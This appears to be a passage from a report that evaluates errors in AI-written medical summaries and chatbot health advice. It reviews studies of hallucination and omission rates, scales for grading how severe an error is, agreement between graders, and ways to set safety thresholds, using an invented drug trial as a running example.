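Understated urgency is also the main concern about ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, researchers gave it 60 written cases in varied forms. It recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), attributes such failures partly to the test's design. Both papers concern advice about symptoms, so neither gives an error rate for summaries of research.

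### Summaries of cancer patients' data

*Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026) examines summaries of data that patients enter in a cancer care app, such as their symptoms, medications, weight and mood. Claude Sonnet 3.7 writes the summaries, which are for clinicians despite the paper's title. The researchers work for Careology, which makes the app.

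A second language model, Mistral, scored 103 of the summaries and gave 23 of them less than full marks for faithfulness. The researchers then read those 23. Some had dates or events in the wrong order, and one described a chemotherapy appointment as upcoming when the patient had already attended it. Others gave values that did not match the record, such as a weight of 93 kg. Others made subtler errors by inferring things the data did not show, such as that a patient had missed medication or that a symptom had improved.

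The patient would know at once that the chemotherapy had already happened, but a clinician might not. The unsupported claim of improvement is more worrying because it could lead a nurse to delay calling a patient who is getting worse.

In some of the 23 cases, the summary had only broken an instruction to name the patient in every sentence, so the total does not mean that 22% of the summaries were wrong. In one printed example, Mistral flagged the date "Nov 21st" because the record had "Nov 21st, 2025", although the two dates do not contradict each other. However, the researchers checked faithfulness only in the summaries that Mistral had marked down, so they would also have missed any errors it missed in the other 80.

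Hospital staff also rated some of the summaries, mostly favourably. Several low ratings concerned medication, and the researchers found that the model had never received the medication data the rater expected to see. Careology now shows the underlying data beside each summary, which makes such gaps easier to notice.

Google's health agent, a more recent system, did better than Gemini on personal health tasks, but 17% of its summaries had safety gaps, according to Diaz (2026) in *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*.

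### Whether people decide better with a language model

Error rates don't measure how a system's output affects people's decisions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect in a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, listed conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

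| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using a model chose the right action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If about a third of the people using a model named one, then about 47% of the control group did.

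Information was lost both in what users told the models and in what they took from the replies. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but about half of those correct suggestions never reached the user's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and users were little better than chance at picking the right ones. In one extreme case, two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain bleed in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

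OpenAI responded that it had phased out the tested model and that its current models are significantly better at health questions, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). This is very likely true, and a better model might also ask for the details that users leave out. But people also ignored correct suggestions, and a more knowledgeable model does not automatically solve that. Similarly, a trial summary could report the bleeding accurately in its fourth paragraph and have no effect on a reader who stopped at the second.

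A language model seems to help with some practical questions. In *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation*, Simmich (2025) randomly assigned 97 Australians to use Microsoft Copilot or Google search to find health services and benefits. Copilot users did clearly better on two of eight tasks. On one, 84% of them named the right service for an aged care application, compared with 58% of the search group. The two groups did not clearly differ on the other six. The scorers did not deduct points for wrong information, which would favour a tool that produces longer answers.

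Larger trials are needed. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people to compare DeepSeek with a search engine, according to its registry entry. The trial ended in July 2025, so its results would also describe models that are now old.

Patients' trust in a bad answer depends partly on whether they know who wrote it. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 people without medical training could not reliably tell AI answers from doctors' answers, and they rated AI answers that physicians had judged inaccurate about as highly as the doctors' answers. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* describes other experiments in which people were less willing to follow a chatbot than a physician. Labeling answers as AI-written may therefore make readers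 more cautious, but those experiments mostly recorded people's intentions rather than their actions.

The best evidence that wording changes patients' beliefs about a treatment comes from human-written texts. In 2019, Boutron and colleagues published three randomised trials in which patients and caregivers read news stories about drug studies, with or without spin. In each trial, spin raised readers' ratings of the treatment's benefit by roughly two points out of 10. In an earlier trial by her team, spin raised clinicians' ratings by 0.71 points. Laypeople may be easier to sway, but some of the difference may come from the texts, because the clinicians read abstracts instead of news stories. None of these trials followed readers to see whether they took a drug.

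### What patients gain

Without the summary, few patients would read the trial report. They would be more likely to read a news story, search the web or go without the information, and a summary with some errors can still be better than those alternatives. In *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* (2025), language models correctly answered about 80% of 150 health questions, compared with 50% to 70% for search engines. The study by Bean and colleagues suggests that users may not get all of that advantage.

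Much medical writing is for clinicians, but a model can explain it to patients in simpler words, as many times as they want. DeVerna and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with the risks, note that a chatbot may be the only affordable source of medical advice for people who face language barriers or have no access to care. They cite a survey in which 65% of Americans who used AI for health advice gave speed as a major reason and 36% said they felt more comfortable looking up health questions privately. However, answers are less accurate in languages other than English, which affects some of the people who could benefit most.

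A clear summary can also improve a consultation. A patient who already knows that the example drug prevents some heart attacks and causes some bleeds can spend the appointment discussing which of the two worries them more. *Generative AI/LLMs for Plain Language Medical Information* reviews studies showing that even early versions of ChatGPT could give patients understandable and satisfying explanations, but it also includes a study that found potentially dangerous statements about treatments and side effects. In the trial of emergency discharge papers, AI drafting made little difference to families' understanding.

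### The bleeding risk in plain language

Simple wording often costs precision. A plain-language summary could express the example trial's rise in major bleeding, from 1% to 2%, in several ways.

| Wording | What a patient could wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| "The drug may cause bleeding." | The bleeding is minor, like a nosebleed |
| "Serious bleeding is rare." | The risk is too small to consider |
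| "The drug doubles the risk of serious bleeding." | A serious bleed is likely |
| "About two in every hundred people who took the drug for two years had serious bleeding, compared with one in every hundred who took a dummy pill." | The reader's own risk must also be two in a hundred |

The word "rare" is especially unreliable. On the scale used in European drug leaflets, a rare side effect occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 people, and one that affects two in 100 is "common". A summary that calls that common side effect "rare" understates its risk by a factor of at least twenty.

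Common readability scores rate the vague versions as easier to read. The Flesch Reading Ease score, which Tiller and colleagues used, depends only on the length of sentences and words, and a higher score means easier text. "The drug may cause bleeding" scores about 100, while the last sentence in the table scores about 60. A developer who adjusts a model to raise this score will therefore make it more likely to drop the numbers.

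Some of the loss is avoidable, as this version shows: "Over two years, about two in every hundred people on the drug had serious bleeding. On a dummy pill, about one in every hundred did." It scores about 69 and keeps every figure. It omits the statistical uncertainty (the data are compatible with about 2 to 18 extra bleeds per 1,000 people), but for most patients that matters less than the comparison with the dummy pill. For deaths, the uncertainty is the main result, so even the simplest summary has to include it.

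Two in a hundred is still only an average. Suppose people who once had a bleeding ulcer have a 5% risk of a major bleed over two years without the drug. If the drug doubles that risk too, it would cause five extra bleeds among 100 of them while preventing about two heart attacks. The example trial does not report results for people with ulcers, so a faithful summary cannot include a figure for them. It can state that the figures are averages and that people who have had a serious bleed should ask about their own risk before starting the drug.

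## How the severity of an error is graded

An error rate counts a wrong date and a tenfold overdose equally. To find out which errors matter, researchers ask clinicians to grade *severity*, meaning how bad any resulting harm would be. They usually grade potential harm, because most studies do not follow patients to see what happened. The main studies concern patient records and consultations, but their scales can be adapted to trial summaries.

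### Major and minor errors

The simplest scale has two levels. An error is *major* if it could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, and *minor* otherwise. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, applied this scale to notes of primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, mainly to see how different prompts affected the notes that a 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote. Fifty doctors checked the 450 notes sentence by sentence. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

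Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, and 84 of those hallucinations (44%) were major. The doctors also found that 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%) contained relevant information that the notes lacked, and 286 of these omissions (16.7%) were major.

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major. But omissions were so much more common that they made up 77% of all major errors.

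About 30% of the hallucinations were negations, which are statements that deny something clinically relevant. The researchers considered these the most worrying because they contradicted the consultation and mostly appeared in the plan, where other staff look for instructions. A summary of the example trial would contain a similar error if it reported a fall in bleeding instead of a rise.

The overall rates are averages across good and bad prompts. One unsuccessful experiment, in which GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from each transcript before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The table compares that experiment with two changes that helped.

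| Change to the prompt or workflow | Hallucinations in 25 notes | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed style rules and an "unknown" option | Major: 4 before, 1 after | 24 before, 10 after | 114 before, 74 after |
| Extracting facts first, then writing | Major: 4 before, 25 after | 24 before, 47 after | 114 before, 188 after |
| Better instructions for notes in a fixed data format | All: 4 before, 3 after | 61 before, 0 after | 130 before, 54 after |

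The successful style rules required the model to include important negative findings, such as the absence of fever, and to list each medicine with its dose, frequency and purpose. The "unknown" option let the model mark an answer as unknown when the transcript did not contain it. Chance could easily explain a fall from four major hallucinations to one, but not the disappearance of 61 major omissions. However, the team compared all the prompts on the same transcripts, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other consultations. A later template produced more major hallucinations than the best style prompt, so developers need to grade the output again after changing a prompt.

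The paper's claim that its best prompts beat human note-takers is weak, because it compares only the model's major errors with an earlier study's figures for clinicians' errors of every severity (about one error and four omissions per note). When the team asked clinicians to write notes from transcripts, the clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

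All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first prompts, and one was its chief executive. The company's clinicians settled disagreements about the errors, and two of the authors scored the errors' effect on safety. However, the transcripts and prompts are public, so outsiders could repeat the experiments.

### A scale from no harm to death

A two-level scale cannot separate an error that leads to an extra appointment from one that could kill the patient. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has a finer scale for harm that patients have suffered. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) adapted this scale to potential harm.

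| Score | What the error could cause |
|---|---|
| 0 | No harm |
| 1 | Emotional distress or inconvenience |
| 2 | Additional treatment |
| 3 | Temporary harm |
| 4 | Permanent harm, including lifelong injury or greater susceptibility to disease |
| 5 | Lifelong injury or disfigurement |
| 6 | Severe permanent harm |
| 7 | Death |

Levels 4 and 5 both include lifelong injury, so two careful graders could give the same error different scores.

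In one study, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 summarised the notes of 100 random visits to a San Francisco emergency department. Two trainee emergency physicians independently checked each summary. Of GPT-4's summaries, 42% contained a hallucination, 47% omitted clinically relevant information, and 10% contained an inaccuracy, meaning a statement that the note contradicted. Only 33% had no errors. A senior emergency physician then scored the potential harm of each GPT-4 error, and the average was 0.57 out of 7.

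The physician scored three errors 4 or more. Two were omissions that scored 4. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency stroke response, and another left out a patient's measured eye pressure. The third error scored 6. The hospital had removed some details from the note to protect the patient's identity, and GPT-4 filled a gap with a diagnosis of vertigo "likely due to a stroke", when the patient had a migraine.

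In ordinary use, the model would see the whole note and have no such gap to fill. Filled-in gaps accounted for 15 of the 48 hallucinations the study lists, so the study probably overstates how often GPT-4 would have invented things in practice. The physician may also have seen little danger in harmless guesses, which may help explain why hallucinations had a lower average score (0.42) than omissions (0.67). In the primary care study, by contrast, doctors were more likely to consider an error major if it was a hallucination than if it was an omission.

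*CARE* (2026), which proposes a way to flag errors in medical summaries, contrasts the 1–2% hallucination rate in the study of controlled note generation with the 42% rate in the study of emergency summaries. Most of this gap arises because the first rate is a share of sentences and the second is a share of summaries. The counts per document are similar, averaging 0.42 hallucinated sentences per primary care note and 0.48 hallucinations per emergency summary.

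The number of errors that score 4 or more is a better guide to danger than an average such as 0.57, because an average can be low even when some errors are very serious. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, of which 99 are harmless and one could kill. Its average score is 0.07. A second system makes 100 errors that could each cause a moment's inconvenience, and its average is 1. The second system's average is about fourteen times as high, though most people would prefer that system.

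The average also depends on whether graders score each error or the whole summary. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) used the same scale to compare a model with doctors across 100 hospital stays. Reviewers who did not know who wrote each summary scored individual errors almost equally, at 1.35 for the model and 1.34 for the doctors. But the model made more errors, 2.91 per summary against 1.82, and its summaries as a whole scored 0.84 against 0.36. Both whole-summary scores were low, but they suggest that the model was riskier than the doctors, a difference that does not appear in the scores for individual errors.

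Harm ratings were also low at a hospital that put such a tool into daily use. TechTarget reports that physicians gave safety feedback on 100 of the tool's unedited summaries. They considered about 88% free of any potential for harm and rated one as likely to cause moderate harm.

Almost any error could kill somebody if enough else went wrong, so graders who give a single score must decide how far-fetched a chain of events to consider. *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (2023), a study of radiology reports and progress notes, dealt with this by having physicians rate the extent of the possible harm and its likelihood separately, imagining that the worse of two summaries went into normal clinical use. Separate ratings let a grader record that an error could be fatal but almost certainly would not be.

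### Harm that has already happened

Hospitals also need to grade errors after they occur. For medication errors, many use the index of the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), a US body. The index has nine categories, A to I, based on whether the error reached the patient and how much harm it caused.

Category A covers circumstances that could lead to an error, such as two drugs with similar labels. In category B, an error occurred but did not reach the patient. In C, the error reached the patient but caused no harm, and in D, the patient needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm or treatment to prevent it. Category E covers temporary harm, F temporary harm that led to a hospital stay, G permanent harm, and H harm that required life-saving treatment. Category I is death.

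The index is useful for learning from incidents, but a category reflects luck and other people's vigilance as well as the error. If a summary gave the dose in the example trial as 50 mg instead of 5 mg, the error would be in category B if a pharmacist refused to dispense that dose, but in category I if the pharmacist was too busy to notice and the patient bled to death. A developer needs a scale of potential harm to judge how dangerous the sentence is before anyone reads it.

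### Counting the patients

The AHRQ and NCC MERP scales apply to one patient at a time. The NHS, the British health service, has five classes for the clinical safety of software, which also depend on whether an error could harm more than one person. Asgari and colleagues used these classes to grade the major errors in their study.

| Class | Harm to one patient | Harm to several patients |
|---|---|---|
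| Catastrophic | None in this class | Death, permanent life-changing incapacity, or severe injury with no early recovery |
| Major | Death, permanent life-changing incapacity, or severe injury with no early recovery | Severe injury with early recovery |
| Considerable | Severe injury with early recovery | Minor injury with no early recovery |
| Significant | Minor injury with no early recovery | Minor injury with early recovery, or inconvenience |
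| Minor | Minor injury with early recovery, or inconvenience | None in this class |

Each class includes psychological harm. For example, severe psychological trauma is in the same class as a severe injury with early recovery. Safety teams then combine the class with the likelihood of the harm to estimate the risk.

An injury moves up one class if it affects several patients instead of one, whether that means two patients or two thousand. The word "major" can cause confusion, because an error that changes a patient's treatment is "major" on the two-level scale but "minor" on the NHS scale if the worst result would be a day of nausea.

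### Four errors graded on two scales

These differences affect which errors a developer would fix first. Suppose that summaries of the example trial contain four errors, two in answers to individual doctors and two in published summaries with thousands of readers. The table grades each error by the worst outcome that is reasonably likely, assuming that readers act on the summary and nobody corrects the error. Both the trial and the outcomes are invented.

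| Error | Who could be harmed | Worst reasonably likely outcome | AHRQ score for potential harm | NHS class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg instead of 5 mg | One doctor's patient | Fatal bleeding | 7 | Major |
| "Without kidney disease" left out | Patients of many readers | Bleeding in the brain that causes permanent disability | 6 | Catastrophic |
| Bleeding results left out | Many patients who read the summary | Bleeding that needs hospital treatment, with early recovery | 3 | Major |
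| "A quarter fewer heart attacks", with no absolute figures | One doctor's low-risk patient | Bleeding that needs hospital treatment, with early recovery | 3 | Considerable |

The wrong dose is the worst error on the AHRQ scale because it could kill, but the missing kidney exclusion is worse on the NHS scale because it could disable several people. The NHS scale also puts the wrong dose in the same class as the missing bleeding results, although their AHRQ scores are four points apart. The missing kidney exclusion and the missing bleeding results have the same AHRQ score because they could cause the same injury, but the kidney exclusion is in a more severe NHS class because its summary has many more readers.

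The two-level scale would not separate these errors at all. Each could change a patient's treatment, so all four are major.

The grades also depend on which outcome graders are told to consider. Some major bleeds are fatal, so a grader who considered the worst possible outcome would give all four errors a 7. A grader who considered the most common outcome might give the last two a 0 or 1, since most people who took the drug would have no major bleed. If a study doesn't report which outcome its graders were told to consider, its grades are hard to compare with those of other studies.

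### Adding up the errors in a summary

A hospital choosing between products needs a total score for each one. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) developed such a score, the Impact Score, in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*. They applied it to seven commercial scribes, tools that turn a recorded consultation into a note. Actors performed eight consultations, and the researchers compared each product's notes with a checked transcript. Four doctors independently rated each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal).

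The average of the four ratings is the error's weight, *w*. The linear version of the Impact Score adds the weights, so five irrelevant errors count as much as one fatal error. The exponential version replaces each weight with e^w − e, where e is about 2.718, and then adds the results.

| Weight | Meaning | Linear score | Exponential score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not relevant | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Negligible | 2 | 4.67 |
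| 3 | Somewhat relevant | 3 | 17.4 |
| 4 | Very relevant, for example because it delays a diagnosis | 4 | 51.9 |
| 5 | Fatal | 5 | 146 |

The exponential version gives irrelevant errors a weight of zero and counts one fatal error as much as 31 negligible ones. This weighting is closer to what a patient would want, but the number 31 comes from the choice of formula, not from evidence about injuries. A steeper curve would raise that number and might change which product looks best.

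Averaging the doctors' ratings before applying the exponential formula also lowers the score when they disagree. If two doctors rate an error 5 and two rate it 3, its weight is 4 and its exponential score is 51.9. Applying the formula to each rating and then averaging the results would give about 82. The higher score is probably more appropriate for an error that half the doctors consider fatal.

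Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors in the scribes' notes. Only 5.3% of omissions had a weight of 4 or more, compared with 17.6% of factual inaccuracies and 18.8% of hallucinations. But because omissions were so common, they still made up 60% of the errors at that level. The GPT-4 notes showed the same pattern, and this agreement is good evidence for it because the two groups tested different systems and used different scales.

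The results also varied with the consultation. The median note had no errors for the headache case but five for the rash case, where the diagnosis was uncertain. A vendor could therefore improve its score by testing on simple cases. Draper and colleagues caution that nobody has validated a threshold for a clinically acceptable Impact Score.

### Whether anyone would notice

If two errors are equally severe, the one that readers miss is more dangerous than the one they notice. *Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis* (FMECA), a method that hospitals already use for other risks, takes this into account. A team lists the ways a process can fail and scores each for how often it occurs, how severe its effects are, and how hard it is to detect. In *Risk Management in Magnetic Resonance*, which applies the method to scanning, each score runs from 1 to 10, and the team multiplies the three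 scores to get a priority between 1 and 1,000.

In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) adapted FMECA to AI-written clinical summaries. A panel of eight experts from different fields defined 14 failure modes and five-point scales for occurrence, severity and *detectability*. Detectability is how likely a reader or a check is to notice an error before anyone acts on it. Reviewers then independently applied the framework to 36 discharge summaries that GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, had written from real records at Geneva University Hospitals.

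Suppose a team rated errors in summaries of the example trial on five-point scales, where a higher detectability score means an error is harder to notice. The wrong dose might score 1 for occurrence, 5 for severity and 2 for detectability, since a pharmacist would probably question it. The missing bleeding results might score 4, 3 and 5, because summaries often leave out side effects and nothing in the text would alert a reader to the omission. Multiplying the scores gives 10 for the wrong dose and 60 for the omission, so the team would work on the omission first, although the wrong dose is more severe.

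Multiplying the scores can also give the same result for errors that differ greatly in severity. If both are easy to notice, a rare, fatal error scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5 and a common, harmless one scores 5 × 1 × 1 = 5. A team should therefore look at the severity scores as well as the products.

Reviewers in Geneva agreed more closely in the second of two rounds, when their agreement was moderate to substantial on which failure modes were present and good on severity and detectability. This is encouraging because *Using Failure Mode, Effect and Criticality Analysis to Improve Safety*, which applied the method to COVID vaccination, describes the choice of failure modes and scores as unavoidably subjective. But the 36 summaries covered only four patients, so reviewers may have agreed partly because they had come to know the cases.

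Detectability scores from one group of readers may not suit another. A pharmacist would notice the 50 mg error at once, but a patient would not. Even clinicians who know the patient catch some errors much more often than others. In the emergency discharge trial, they missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. A framework for summaries of clinical trials would need separate detectability scores for clinicians and patients. It would also need to cover failure modes that discharge summaries don't have, such as giving a relative risk with no absolute figures.

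### Why graders disagree

The harm from an error depends on the patient. A trial summary that leaves out the bleeding results could seriously harm someone who has had an ulcer, but do no harm to someone who would have accepted the risk anyway. A grader can look up whether the patient in a discharge summary had an ulcer, but has to imagine who will read a trial summary, and two graders may imagine different readers.

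The severity of an error also depends on the reader's role. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians on summaries of patient charts by an early version of GPT-4. One summary described severe aortic stenosis, a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve, as moderate. A cardiologist who had just examined the valve would ignore the mistake, but an emergency physician meeting the patient for the first time might choose the wrong treatment.

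Doctors in different specialties can also disagree about how harmful the same text is. In *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, oncologists considered one model's conclusions slightly less harmful than those of a second model or a human, while radiologists saw no significant difference.

Researchers often measure agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when two graders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Suppose two doctors each mark 10 out of 100 statements as wrong, but only 4 of those statements are the same. They agree on 88% of all statements (the 4 that both marked and the 84 that neither marked). By chance they would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33.

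Agreement between clinicians can be low. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026), 31 Belgian clinicians judged 30 summaries of hospital letters. Kappa was 0.36 for a typical pair of clinicians and ranged from 0.07 to 0.56. Agreement was weakest on the medication section, which also had the most hallucinations. The clinicians judged only whether each item was present and correct, which should be easier than judging how much harm an error could do.

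The same study also reports an intraclass correlation, another measure of reliability, of 0.945, where 1 is perfect agreement. Deschepper and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the two figures to questions about layout, which almost everyone answered "yes". The number of clinicians may also explain much of the gap, because the average of many opinions varies far less than a single opinion. By a standard formula, if one grader's reliability is 0.36, the average of 31 graders has a reliability of (31 × 0.36) / (1 + 30 × 0.36), or about 0.95. A hospital with one or two reviewers can expect a reliability much closer to 0.36.

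Written definitions help graders agree. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had language models grade how much each fact from a consultation mattered. Two models barely agreed without written criteria (kappa 0.18), while two models given criteria reached 0.66. The researchers had also changed one or both models and the set of facts, so the criteria may not explain all of the improvement. Two clinicians then each applied the criteria to different findings. Their grades matched the existing ones in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away, though the second result means less because the scale has only three grades (critical, supporting and peripheral). Fox works for Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems.

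Graders can also reduce guesswork by grading the kind of failure instead of predicting an injury. *MedFailBench* (2026), a test of medical AI built by a clinician, uses a five-level scale. Level 1 is awkward wording with low clinical risk, and level 4 is a failure that could delay urgent care or make an unsafe action seem normal. Level 3 covers missing information that "could mislead", which describes nearly every serious omission from a trial summary. Such a scale may be easier to apply, but it would give a missing kidney exclusion the same grade as a missing side effect.

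Raters can disagree about what counts as an error before they grade its severity, and if one rater misses an error, there is no point in comparing their severity grades for it. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, three raters looked for errors in psychiatric notes that a model had rewritten for patients. Their agreement on what counted as an error was 0.64 on a scale similar to kappa, just below the 0.67 that researchers commonly recommend as a minimum.

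### Grading what is missing

A grader can judge the severity of a hallucination by asking what a reader would do after believing it, but for an omission the grader has to ask what the reader would have done with the missing information. If a summary leaves out a drug's bleeding results, for example, the severity depends on whether the reader would have refused the drug, asked about their own risk, or taken it anyway.

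Even establishing that a fact is missing can be hard. Fox and colleagues built test notes by deleting known facts from complete notes. Of 1,791 facts, 32% appeared in more than one place, so deleting one sentence often left the information elsewhere. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. A grader who notices a gap in one section may therefore call an omission critical when the reader would find the fact two paragraphs later. A grader may also make the opposite mistake and accept a passing mention of bleeding near the end of a trial summary, though most readers never get that far.

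Comparing an AI summary with an expert's version can still miss omissions, because experts leave things out too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one important discrepancy, and notes in the larger collection averaged more than ten. Missing facts were the most common kind overall. If the expert's summary of the example trial lacked the bleeding results, an AI summary that also left them out would not be marked down for it.

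Graders of trial summaries could agree in advance on a short list of facts and how much each one matters. They might rate the population, dose, main benefit and serious harms as critical, and the number of participating hospitals as peripheral. Trials are better suited to this than consultations because researchers report most of them in a similar way. But a general list would still miss facts that matter only to some readers, such as an interaction with a drug that few people take.

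### One error, thousands of readers

None of the scales deals well with a mistake that affects many people, as an error in a trial summary can. Suppose 1,000 people who have had a bleeding ulcer read a published summary that omits the bleeding results, and start the drug. If the drug doubles their 5% two-year risk of a major bleed, as in the earlier example, it will cause about 50 extra bleeds. The AHRQ score for the omission is still 3, the same as for one reader. The NHS class is "major", the same as for two readers or a single fatal overdose.

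None of the scales subtracts benefits either. The drug would also prevent about 20 heart attacks among those 1,000 people if it worked as well for them as in the trial. For people without an ulcer, it would prevent more heart attacks than it caused bleeds, so a summary that left out the bleeding might reduce the total number of serious events. Readers would still lose the chance to weigh the two risks themselves, a loss that no level on these scales describes.

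The number of people harmed also depends on how consistently the error appears. Every reader of a published summary sees the same error, whereas a chatbot may include the bleeding results in one answer and leave them out of the next. An evaluator who finds the omission in one chatbot answer therefore needs to know how often it recurs to estimate how many people it could affect.

Shared errors are also harder to correct. When one doctor misreads a trial, a colleague who read it properly may object. If both have read the same incorrect summary, they will agree, and each may take the other's agreement as confirmation.

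## Ways to set a safety threshold

Severity grades show which errors matter most, but someone still has to decide how many errors are acceptable. A *safety threshold* is the level of error or expected harm above which a developer may not release a system or must withdraw it. There are five main ways to set a threshold, and the same system can pass under one and fail under another.

### No tolerable rate of serious error

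The simplest rule is to allow no serious errors, and many patients expect this of machines. In interviews for *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish women accepted missed cancers from radiologists much more readily than from AI. They felt that it is human to make mistakes, but most expected technology used in healthcare to make none. Two of them explained that one radiologist may miss a few cancers in a day, but a flaw in an AI system can affect many patients. This concern applies equally to AI-written summaries.

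Chatbots are far from meeting this standard. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports major safety errors in 3.3% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers to patients' questions about respiratory problems, 6.0% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 10.0% of Grok 4.1's. Even a perfect test result would not prove that a system makes no serious errors. In *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, GPT-5.3 gave no unsafe advice about abnormal cervical screening results when its prompt included guideline material, but the confidence interval for the rate of unsafe answers extended up to 6%.

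The rule could also make summaries worse, because a developer can avoid false statements by having the system say less, and the omissions may be more dangerous. *IatroBench* (2026) scores six models separately for harm from what they say and harm from what they leave out. All six scored worse on omissions. GPT-5.2, for example, averaged 0.09 for harmful statements and 1.13 for harmful omissions. (Opus, one of the models tested, also did the scoring, so the ranking of models is less reliable than the gap between each model's two scores.) Under a rule against false statements, a developer could delete every sentence about bleeding from a summary of the example trial without breaking the rule. If the rule also covered omissions, a developer could be sure of complying only by not publishing summaries at all.

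A supporter of the rule could apply it only to a short list of errors that software can block. For example, a program can compare every dose in a summary with the doses in the trial report and withhold the summary if one doesn't match, which would catch a summary that says 50 mg instead of 5 mg. Zero is a reasonable target for errors like that, but no check this simple exists for an overstated benefit or a missing side effect, so a developer needs another rule for those.

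### Parity with human writers

One way to set a threshold is to require that a system make no more mistakes than human writers do. Such a system should add no risk, and it saves time. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) make this argument for summaries of patient records in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*. Doctors in their study took a median of seven minutes to read a simulated primary care record, when a standard British appointment lasts ten. GPT-4 took 16 seconds to summarise one. If its summaries are as good as doctors', the researchers argue, the time saved may be reason enough to use it.

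How often people make mistakes depends on the task. Shemtob and colleagues had both GPT-4 and doctors summarise 70 simulated records. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), three senior emergency physicians checked ward round records for 256 real patients with acute poisoning. Each patient had one version written by a physician and two by language models. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), five doctors looked for errors in notes on 57 mock consultations. These three studies concern patient records. The closest figure for human error in trial summaries comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), which pooled 46 studies of how accurately medical texts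 describe the research they cite.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Human writers | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Errors per record | 1.38 | 2.31 (GPT-5.1), 2.56 (DeepSeek-V3.2) |
| Shemtob and colleagues | Inaccuracies in all 70 summaries | 12 | 11 (GPT-4) |
| Moramarco and colleagues | Incorrect statements per note | 1.3 | 3.9 (models from 2022) |
| Moramarco and colleagues | Omissions per note | 3.9 | 6.6 (models from 2022) |
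| Baethge and Jergas | Claims that misrepresent the cited study | 16.9%, about half of them seriously | Not tested |

In the poisoning study, the most recent of the direct comparisons, the models made more errors than the physicians and so would fail a parity test based on error count. Most of the extra errors were omissions, since the physicians invented information about as often as the models did. However, DeepSeek's records scored slightly higher on average for overall quality than the physicians' (24.14 against 23.86 out of 25), so DeepSeek would pass a parity test based on that score.

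Two of the physicians' 256 records (0.8%) contained errors that could cause permanent harm or worse, compared with five of GPT-5.1's (2%) and eight of DeepSeek's (3.1%). Zhu and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.02), but a standard chi-squared test on the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.16. The counts are evidence that the models were more dangerous, but they do not establish it.

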